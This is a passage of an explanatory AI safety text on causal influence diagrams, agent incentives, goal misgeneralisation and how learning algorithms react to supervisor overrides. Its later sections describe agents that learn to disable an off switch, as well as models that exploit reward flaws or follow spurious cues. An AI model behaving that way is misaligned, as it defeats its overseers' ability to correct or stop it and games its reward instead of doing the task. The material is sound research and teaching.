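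The method also assumes that we know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues consider this less of a problem than it may seem, because many of the relationships follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. The arrow from clicks to reward is one of these. But designers can't tell from the design whether posts change opinions or whether changed opinions lead to clicks, and the incentive on opinions depends on both.

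They add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. For instance, if a user could mute the recommender for some weeks, the arrow from posts to opinions would apply only in the other weeks, which a single fixed graph can't naturally show.

The single-decision test can also give the wrong answer when several parts of a system learn at once. Everitt and colleagues describe an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm, in which a critic learns to predict reward and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. If we treat the two as separate agents, the actor's utility is the critic's score. The action affects the state of the environment, but no directed path leads from the state to the score, so by this test the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. It nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control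 the state, because the critic adjusts its scores to match the rewards that follow. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the test is safe to use when nothing else in the system adapts to the intervention in question.

### Side effects

An agent may also influence a variable that has no bearing on its reward. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. A path leads from Bob's decision through the insurance payment to his utility, while the path from his decision to the car ends there. The payment therefore satisfies the test for an instrumental control incentive and the car does not, although the fire affects both.

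An agent can influence a variable even when it has no incentive to. Carey and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks it would get if opinions had not changed. This objective removes the route to reward through opinions, but the arrow from posts to opinions remains. If the system has only polarising posts to choose from, users' opinions will shift whatever the objective is.

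Armstrong and Gorman raise a harder problem in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns reward when the players buy items. It can match a beginner with a skilled opponent who carries an expensive, flashy sword. The beginner loses, concludes that the sword decided the match, and buys one. The designers could change the objective so that it ignores how the match alters the player's ranking of the items. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, which also affects purchases. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if the two changes are correlated, the AI can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the ranking, even though no path through the ranking leads to its reward.

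The researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that a policy can still influence a variable it has no incentive to control. They maintained that the concept captures the narrower question of whether controlling a variable can be a subgoal on the way to utility. They also renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Carey and colleagues had already warned that ruling out an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. To rule out manipulation of opinions, we would therefore have to check every variable that tends to change with them, as well as their own place in the graph.

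### Intention

Even when a variable lies on a route to reward, influencing it may not be the reason for the agent's choice. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of such reasons. Roughly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage, which gets him the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He would not have done it if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have done it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

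An invented variation on the recommender shows how this differs from an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a sensational post gets the most clicks even though it annoys some users, who then click less. Annoyance has an instrumental control incentive because expected clicks would rise if the sensational post annoyed users only as much as a mild one does. The definition requires a difference in expected utility, which can be a gain or a loss. But the system does not choose the post in order to annoy people, because a mild post would be an even worse choice if it were guaranteed to annoy them just as much.

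If a mild post were guaranteed to shift opinions as much as a polarising one, it would earn 0.52, still less than the polarising post's 0.60, so by the first approximation the system did not intend to change the user's opinion. Ward and colleagues give a second definition for cases like this, such as a woman who donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, when no single benefit would have been enough. An outcome now counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the other action just as good, as long as no smaller part of the set would do so. For the recommender, we can add the style of the post as a variable between the decision and the clicks. Guaranteeing only the polarising style brings the mild post to 0.35, and guaranteeing only the opinion shift brings it to 0.52, but guaranteeing both brings it to 0.60,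 so the system intends both. Their final version applies the test to particular circumstances, so that an agent does not intend a result that would have come about by luck whatever it did.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues repeat an example from philosophy in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it in that way, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else. For this reason, the diagram in their main definition represents the agent's beliefs, whereas an analysis of incentives normally uses a diagram of the real environment.

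Despite these differences, the same graphical test works for both concepts. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if the outcome variable lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility, and that every graph with such a path is compatible with some model in which the agent intends that outcome. We therefore cannot tell from the graph alone whether an agent that could benefit from a route intends to use it.

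Since nobody can directly observe a neural network's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test of intention. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They proved that this test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility if the agent finds an optimal policy under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. Real systems may not meet these conditions, and the intervention can give misleading results. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence also named the explosive. It may have revealed what the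 text was about, or led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

The behavioural test gave a clearer result for CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels where its position varied. When they put the coin directly in front of the first agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. The second agent changed course when the coin moved, so by the same test it intended to get the coin. In a diagram of the game, the coin lies on the path from action to reward for both agents.

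## From an incentive in the diagram to reliance in the policy

A trained policy relies on a route if blocking or altering that route changes its behaviour. It is tempting to predict reliance straight from the diagram: the graph admits an incentive on a variable, so the trained agent will use the route through that variable. The prediction follows only if five premises hold:

1. The diagram is right, and detailed enough to distinguish the routes in question.
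2. The incentive that the graph admits is present in this particular system.
3. All the optimal policies use the same route.
4. The trained policy is close to optimal.
5. The training data separate that route from its rivals.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) calls incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams descriptive and argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

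### Omitted and merged variables

In the grass-and-sand maze of Déletang and colleagues, a hidden coin flip decides both where the pill is and what the floor is made of. An analyst who did not know about the coin might draw the pill's side and the floor as unrelated. With or without the coin in the diagram, the graphical test would find that the pill's side is a requisite observation and the floor is not. But these models treat all unmodelled randomness as independent, so two variables with no connection in the graph must vary independently. The analyst's model would therefore contain all four combinations of pill and floor, as in agent B's training, where only a policy that follows the pill is optimal. The analyst could not tell from this model that agent A could earn just as much by following the floor.

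An experiment may not reveal the missing variable either. Moving the pill shows that something else guides agent A, but Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying it can be much harder.

A diagram can also merge variables that a policy treats differently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent that runs to the end might be heading for the wall or just moving right, and a diagram with a single variable for "the end of the level" cannot distinguish the two. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

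Treating a whole episode as one decision can hide a route in the same way. In another maze from Déletang and colleagues, a tile at the start indicates which arm holds the reward, and the agent then walks up a wide corridor, seeing only one tile around itself. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both chose the correct arm in at least 97% of runs. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor shortly before the junction, the agent with memory still chose correctly with probability 0.996. For the other agent, the probability fell to 0.107 in one direction and 0.004 in the other, because it had kept track of the tile by walking along the side where the reward would be. An arrow from the tile to the choice of arm is correct for both agents, but a diagram must include the agent's position in the corridor to show how they differ.

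Despite these examples, a diagram of a complicated system can still be trustworthy, because many of the arrows follow from the system's design, as they do in *MONA*. Where designers are unsure whether one environmental variable affects another, they can draw the arrow anyway. Any model that fits the graph without the arrow also fits the graph with it, so whatever the fuller graph rules out is ruled out whether or not the effect exists. But the fuller graph rules out less. If the university in the grade example suspects that gender affects grades directly, it can add that arrow, but gender then becomes a requisite observation and the test no longer rules it out. This precaution does not help with variables that nobody has thought of.

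### An incentive the graph admits can be absent

Even if the diagram is right, a particular system can lack an incentive that the diagram allows. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two environments with the same causal diagram. The agent does best by setting only the first of two variables in one environment and only the second in the other, so no one could work out which to set from the diagram alone.

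The maze shows how much the numbers matter. As before, $C$ is the coin flip, $R$ the pill's side, $F$ the floor and $T$ the arm the agent chooses. With $U$ for its reward, the arrows are

$$C \to R, \quad C \to F, \quad R \to T, \quad F \to T, \quad R \to U, \quad T \to U$$

and the two arrows into $T$ from $R$ and $F$ are information links. The floor is nonrequisite if $R$ and $T$ together d-separate it from $U$. The path $F \to T \to U$ is closed because we know $T$, and $F \leftarrow C \to R \to U$ is closed because we know $R$. Knowing $T$ does open the collider in $F \to T \leftarrow R \to U$, but $R$ is the middle of a fork on that path and closes it again. The one remaining path, $F \leftarrow C \to R \to T \to U$, also runs through $R$. The pill's side, by contrast, has an arrow directly to the reward, which nothing can block. The graph therefore rules out a response incentive on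 the floor and admits one on the pill's side and on the coin flip.

Now add the probabilities from agent A's training. Call a floor "left" if it accompanied a pill on the left there, and "right" if it accompanied a pill on the right. (The text and the table of the original paper disagree about which of the two was grass, but nothing here depends on it.) Each matching pair occurs half the time, so a policy's expected reward is

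$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(T = l \mid R = l, F = l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(T = r \mid R = r, F = r)$$

The mismatched mazes do not appear in this formula, so a policy can do anything in them and still be optimal. Leaving aside policies that randomise, there are four possibilities:

| Optimal policy | Pill left, right floor | Pill right, left floor |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the pill | Left | Right |
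| Follow the floor | Right | Left |
| Go left if either cue points left | Left | Left |
| Go right if either cue points right | Right | Right |

Neither the floor nor the pill has a response incentive here, because one optimal policy ignores the floor and another ignores the pill. Only the coin flip has one, because changing it changes both cues and makes all four policies choose the other arm.

So the prediction "the agent will respond to the pill" can fail even when the graph is correct. Fixing this requires quantifying the effects in the graph, which is easy for a maze but much harder for a recommender system, whose designers would have to estimate how posts change opinions and how opinions change clicks.

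The numbers also have to come from the training environment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. An analyst who worked out the incentives in the test environment would have found no reason to collect the surplus keys, but the policy reflected the incentives of the training environment.

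### Ties between optimal policies

A response incentive on a variable means that every optimal policy responds to that variable, but different policies may do so through different routes. Requiring all optimal policies to share a route is therefore an additional condition. In agent A's mazes, every optimal policy responds to the coin flip, some through the pill and others through the floor. Even a correct diagram with correct numbers doesn't determine which of the two routes a trained agent uses.

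Déletang and colleagues settled the question for their two agents with the experiment described at the start. In each run they picked one of agent A's two training mazes at random, then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other arm, and recorded which arm the agent entered. They also varied the floor at random. Their full estimates, based on 1,000 runs, were as follows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
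|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the pill is placed on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is placed on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the experimenters lay the left floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right when the experimenters lay the right floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

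The estimation method starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely, so even an agent that never errs scores slightly below 1. An agent that succeeded in all 250 runs would score 0.996.

Placing the pill on the left instead of the right raised agent A's chance of going left by less than one percentage point, from 0.527 to 0.536, but changed agent B's by 99 points. Changing the floor made a difference of 98 points for agent A and about one for agent B. Agent A had therefore learned something very close to "follow the floor", one of the four optimal policies, even though the graph contains no incentive for any agent to do so. The experiment had one agent of each kind, so it shows that training can produce this policy but not how often it does.

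Despite the tie, we can still predict that an optimal agent trained like A will go to the other arm if the coin lands differently, because all the tied policies do this. Agent B's training left no such tie, and the diagram's prediction that B would respond to the pill and could ignore the floor was correct.

Two cues that never disagree, as in toy mazes, are probably rare in large and varied datasets, but exact ties can arise without them. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports policies that gave different weights to each input but behaved exactly the same in a task, which the researchers confirmed by formal verification. When conditions changed, the policies behaved differently. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the same problem for the motives of future AI systems. One system might have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and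 another a collection of habits shaped by reward, and both could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Nobody could tell which had emerged from their behaviour in training alone.

### Policies that are only close to optimal

Real training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, and a policy can come very close to the maximum reward while using the wrong route. Suppose that the pill and floor disagree in a fraction $q$ of the training mazes. If a policy finds the pill in a share $a$ of the matching mazes and a share $b$ of the mismatched ones, its expected reward is

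$$\mathbb{E}[U] = (1 - q)\,a + q\,b$$

When $q > 0$, following the pill is the only optimal policy, and the pill's side has a response incentive. But a policy that follows the floor still earns $1 - q$. With $q = 0.02$, it finds the pill 98% of the time, which most people would call a success.

By the same formula, a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum misses the pill in at most a share $\varepsilon / q$ of the mismatched mazes. This bound is looser when $q$ is smaller, so a high score is weaker evidence of which route the policy uses when the two routes rarely disagree. With $q = 0.02$, for example, we would have to know that the average reward is within 0.002 of the maximum to be sure that the agent finds the pill in at least 90% of the mismatched mazes.

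A related difficulty is that a neural network may be unable to make full use of what it observes, as an optimal policy would. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) further trained language models on multiple-choice questions where a note reading "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. An ideal agent that could answer every question would not need the note. Without it, the trained models were right only 72 to 78% of the time on average. With the note beside a wrong option, they chose that option 97 to 100% of the time. Following the note worked better for these models than working out the answer, although the two routes were equally good for an ideal agent.

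Limited ability can also have the opposite effect and keep an agent from picking up a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In some experiments, every factual question carried a tag, such as one that looked like a reference to a web index, and the model learned to search when it saw the tag. On a set of school mathematics problems, where searching is no help, it searched 40.1% of the time with the web-index tag and 0.9% without. When the mathematical questions carried code-related tags instead, those tags caused little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. During training, the model had improved a great deal at the factual questions and hardly at all at the mathematical ones.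 *Spurious Tool Use* suggests that a shortcut forms only once the agent has learned to use the relevant tool.

Near-optimality does have the advantage that we can measure it directly in the training environment, which we cannot do with reliance. It takes more care after a change in the environment, when an agent may fail because it uses another route or because it can no longer do the task at all. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through the environment, $\tau$. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is an arbitrary program $d$ that pursues nothing. With $\eta$ for the prior probability of each reward function or program, a low-scoring agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if, on average over its paths,

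$$\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the place where its goal used to be. The probability was 0.067 for a policy that had memorised a path and got lost when its starting point moved. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. It scores policies on a proxy goal that played no part in their training, using levels where the proxy and the real goal call for different behaviour. A policy that scores badly on the real goal and well on the proxy has kept its abilities but uses them for something else.

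### How much training data it takes to separate two routes

The maze formula implies that any disagreement between the cues, however rare, makes the right route the only optimal one. How much disagreement is needed in practice has to be found by experiment, and researchers first studied this in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally, in which an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. When the coin was always at the end of the level, a policy that never looked for it could be optimal, and the agent generally ignored the coin once the researchers moved it.

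They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The agents became much more likely to go for the coin even when only 2% of levels had it in a random place. By the calculation above, ignoring the coin would have reduced their reward by at most 2%, so a small difference in reward was enough to change the route. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

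Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. The agent learned to go to that corner, and it still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. Agents trained on larger regions did better, but they still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

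Yang and colleagues found a threshold that was higher still. They varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual, using a tag that asked for the answer in a particular format, and measured how much the tag increased searching on hard mathematics problems:

| Tagged questions that were factual | Increase in searching on mathematics (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
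| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The model still searched because of the tag when a fifth of the tagged questions were mathematical, whereas in CoinRun a fiftieth of the levels had been enough to make a large difference. One likely reason is that the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that searches unnecessarily can ignore the results and still answer correctly, so following the tag often did not lower the reward, even when the tag and the question pointed to different tools. To separate two routes, the training data must include cases where the routes lead to different actions, and those actions must earn different rewards. The exact share of such cases needed is uncertain, because each figure comes from a single training run.

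Jia and Wu also varied how reliable their note was. On science questions, they trained one version of a model with a note that always marked the correct option and another with a note that did so half the time. When the note marked a wrong option, the first version chose that option in 94.6% of cases and the second in 5.3%. The second version answered 91% of questions correctly without the note, so it had little to gain from following an unreliable one. On mathematics questions, reliance rose steeply as the note became more accurate, but models from different developers began to rely on it at different levels of accuracy.

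### Which of two equally good cues training favours

When two cues are equally good and never disagree, neither the diagram nor the reward determines which one a policy will use. Déletang and colleagues suggest that agent A followed the floor because it was the more salient feature, but they did not vary how salient it was.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger version of this test. They trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and recorded which of two new objects each agent went to first. Their agents usually followed shape, but the result depended on the particular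 features. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly influenced by the diamond shape. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all. No general rule that training favours colour, or that it favours shape, fits both experiments.

A feature may be salient because it accounts for much of the variation in the raw input. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) studied a network trained to sort handwritten digits into low and high. In the training images, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high ones were green. The study found that networks learn the features with the most variation early in training. This favoured colour, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation between images,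 even though it was a less reliable guide than the digit itself. The network learned from labelled examples rather than reward, so the result may not carry over to agents.

For language models, the meaning of a cue can also matter. When Yang and colleagues put code-related tags on the factual questions, the tags predicted that a search would help just as reliably as the web-index tag had. Yet they increased searching on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with 39.2 for the web-index tag. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning to rate image quality. The researchers made one of four cues in the prompt correlate with human ratings during training, then reversed that correlation afterwards. With cues that described the quality outright, the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings fell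 from about 0.88 to roughly zero. Text length had a smaller effect, and a bare label of A or B had hardly any. The models had responded to some of the descriptive cues before this training, so part of the difference came from what they had learned earlier.

A model can learn to rely on a note even when its wording is meaningless. Jia and Wu replaced "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" and trained new models, which followed a misplaced note at least 99% of the time. The wording may not have mattered because the note always appeared right beside the correct option during training. Models trained on the same questions without notes followed a misplaced one only 12 to 16% of the time, so the dependence came mainly from training with the notes.

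Brown and Young go further and try to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. In their model, each feature of an object has a value to the agent, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole is worth pursuing. More salient features gain value faster. In the simplest version, where features do not affect one another and all values start at zero, an object that shares only the goal's shape ends up with this fraction of the goal's value:

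$$\frac{s_{\text{shape}}^2}{s_{\text{shape}}^2 + s_{\text{colour}}^2}$$

Here $s$ stands for the salience of each feature. If shape is twice as salient as colour, an object with the right shape and the wrong colour gets four fifths of the goal's value, and one with the right colour and the wrong shape gets one fifth. The agent should then choose the object with the right shape. The full version also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. When fitted to 298 agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the comparisons that were not close to a tie, compared with 84.2% for the simplest version.

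The agent's earlier training matters too. Many of the agents had learned to pursue one object and then another, and they continued to value features of the first object that the second did not share. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3% of comparisons.

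These predictions depend on the salience of each feature and the order of the tasks, which a causal influence diagram does not contain. Brown and Young had to estimate salience from the behaviour of agents they had already trained, though a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. They tested the model on one kind of network with one learning algorithm, in mazes where objects differed only in colour and shape. There is no comparable general model of when an agent will use one observation as a proxy for another. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues list as an open question when a system has an incentive to use such a proxy.

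## How the learning algorithm changes which routes count

Brown and Young fitted their model to agents trained with a single learning algorithm. Another algorithm can produce a different policy from the same environment and reward, even if it searches equally well. Some algorithms leave certain causes of reward out of their calculations, so the policies they converge on ignore a route that exists in the environment. To predict those policies, we have to analyse a diagram of the problem the algorithm in effect solves, which may have fewer arrows than a diagram of the environment.

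In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked this out for agents that cannot always carry out the action they choose. A supervisor might step in, a safety limit might block a robot's movement, or a motor might be worn out.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

In a Markov decision process, write $R(s,a)$ for the reward an agent receives when it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ for the state it faces next. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule,

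$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. The rule can depend on the whole policy as well as on its choice in the current state, so the definition also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

In an influence diagram, there is a response incentive on the override rule if training would have produced a different policy had the rule been different. Langlois and Everitt draw the rule as a chance variable with arrows to the executed actions and to the choice of policy. They include the arrow to the policy because the rule affects the training data, which in turn affect the policy. Kenton and colleagues object that this arrow makes the rule look like something the agent observes while it acts. They prefer to put policies and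 override rules in a separate layer of the graph, apart from the events the agent can observe.

With all these arrows in place, the rule affects reward through the executed actions, so the graph admits a response incentive on the rule. If we delete the arrows from the rule to the executed actions, the rule no longer affects reward, and the graph no longer admits the incentive. Which diagram to use depends on the algorithm's objective.

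### What each algorithm optimises

An invented example shows the differences. A delivery robot can take a flat road, which earns a reward of 5, or a steep one. On the steep road it can drive fast for 10, drive slowly for 6, or stop for 0. When the robot chooses to drive fast, a speed limiter makes it stop 90% of the time. There is no discounting.

The simplest objective is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies, measuring the total reward of each, and moving towards the ones that scored well. They use no information about how actions lead to reward, so anything that affects the total, including the rule, can affect which policy scores highest. Driving fast on the steep road earns only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, so the best policy is to take the steep road slowly.

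The other algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analyse estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, which is the expected total reward from executing that action and then carrying on. Their policies choose the action with the highest value. The values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

and the algorithms differ in what they use for the next action, $a'$.

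Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best action in the next state. This objective, known as Bellman optimality, doesn't depend on the override rule. The rule changes how often each action is executed, and so how much the algorithm learns about it, but not the value it converges on. In the example, the robot still drives fast one time in ten, and the algorithm records a reward of 10 for doing so. The rest of the time, it records a reward of 0 for stopping. The algorithm therefore learns to take the steep road and drive fast, which earns 1 on average with the override. Langlois and Everitt proved that every policy satisfying Bellman optimality is optimal for the same environment without the override.

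Sarsa evaluates the policy it is following, so for $a'$ it uses that policy's next action. When something can override the agent, this could mean either the action the policy chooses or the one that is executed. Virtual Sarsa uses the chosen action, so the rule is again absent from the equation and the robot drives fast on the steep road. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. Entering the steep road is then worth only 1, because the limiter usually stops the robot there, so the robot takes the flat road instead. If it does end up on the steep road, it still chooses to drive fast, because the recorded value of driving fast is 10. The values learned by Empirical Sarsa therefore reflect overrides at later steps, but not an override of the action the robot is choosing now.

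| Algorithm | Next action in the equation | Robot's policy | Average reward | Does the policy depend on the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Not used | Steep road, slowly | 6 | Yes |
| Q-learning | Highest-valued | Steep road, fast | 1 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chosen | Steep road, fast | 1 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed | Flat road | 5 | Only through later steps |

The table shows that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it adapts to such modifications. On-policy algorithms learn from the behaviour of the policy they are evaluating, while off-policy algorithms can learn about one policy while following another. Leike and colleagues had suggested that this difference explained why Sarsa adapted in their earlier experiments and Q-learning did not. Q-learning is off-policy and the other three algorithms are on-policy, but virtual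 Sarsa ignores the rule just as Q-learning does, while evolution strategies take full account of it.

What the agent learns also depends on whether the designers record the chosen action or the executed one. Q-learning ignored the limiter because it recorded the executed action. If it had recorded the chosen action, driving fast would have had a value of 1, and the robot would have learned to drive slowly. The override would then count as part of how the environment responds to a choice. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can treat an override this way only if its rule depends on nothing about the policy except the policy's choice in the current state.

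Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to converge on. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, one action looks best unless the policy always chooses it. In that case, the rule replaces the action with a harmful one, which makes the original choice look worse than an alternative. As a result, no policy consistently chooses the action that has the highest value under that policy.

### Testing the predictions

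Langlois and Everitt trained all four types of agent in four small environments, using UH-CMA-ES as the evolution strategy. In one environment, which they designed, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and a supervisor may abort the real task because of how the policy behaves in simulation. Two more come from Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent has disabled its off switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its actions are then replaced by random ones. In the last environment, the agent makes a single choice between arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, under a rule that favours whichever arms the policy makes least likely.

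| Algorithm | Simulated or real task | Off-Switch | Whisky-Gold | One-step choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores the rule | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores the rule | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses it only to choose the task | Adapts to it | Adapts to it | Ignores it |
| UH-CMA-ES | Adapts to the rule | Adapts to it | Adapts to it | Adapts to it |

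These results match the theory, including the prediction that empirical Sarsa should ignore the rule when there are no later steps. The evidence is clearest in the first environment, where all 100 runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy. In Off-Switch, some virtual Sarsa runs alternated between strategies, probably because the researchers used a fixed learning rate to save time, whereas the theory requires one that shrinks.

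The first environment also shows how far an algorithm can depart from maximising reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa happened to start with the behaviour the supervisor wanted, which earned close to 2 per episode, but training moved them to a policy that the supervisor nearly always aborted, for an average of −2.6. UH-CMA-ES ended with 2.7. Langlois and Everitt still consider the two low-scoring agents arguably the most desirable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

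But ignoring the rule is not always safer. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that cannot account for supervision also cannot account for damage to itself, unless the designers record the two kinds of override differently.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the analysis as a way to find out which causal assumptions an algorithm makes about its environment. Those assumptions are still unknown for some common algorithms. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE on the one-step choice. It split its choices almost evenly between the two better arms and earned −0.54, less than the −0.46 that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa earned by ignoring the rule. They leave an explanation to future work. The gap is significant because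 the usual methods for training language models with reinforcement learning descend from REINFORCE.

Direct reward maximisation used to be impractical for large models, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they make copies of the model with random noise $\varepsilon_n$ added to the parameters $\theta$, scaled by $\sigma$, and score each copy's answers. They then move the parameters towards the noise that went with high scores:

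$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $R_n$ is the normalised score of copy $n$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Thirty copies were enough for a 3-billion-parameter model to reach 60.5% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 32.5% for the best of the reinforcement learning methods.

Langlois and Everitt's analysis implies that this method should be sensitive to every route from the policy to its score. But Qiu and colleagues report that it is less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They attribute this to the noise, which makes the method favour parameters whose neighbours also score well, producing a population that is harder to push into a hack. The two findings are compatible because training may find only some of the routes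 that the objective allows to affect the policy, and which ones it finds depends on the search.

### Outer training loops

A diagram can also leave out a route because the algorithm optimises only immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their future performance by changing the data they will receive. For example, a news recommender could drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the system would learn it given enough capacity and training, pursued if the system does it, and hidden if the incentive is present but not revealed.

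In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it does not observe. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The agent learns by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward counts. The diagram of what it optimises has no path from its move to a later reward, so it should learn to defect, and in the experiments it did.

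Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Although each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, many now learned to cooperate. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement. Population-based training had added a route from a learner's move, through its later reward, to its survival in the population, which the learner's own training did not optimize for.

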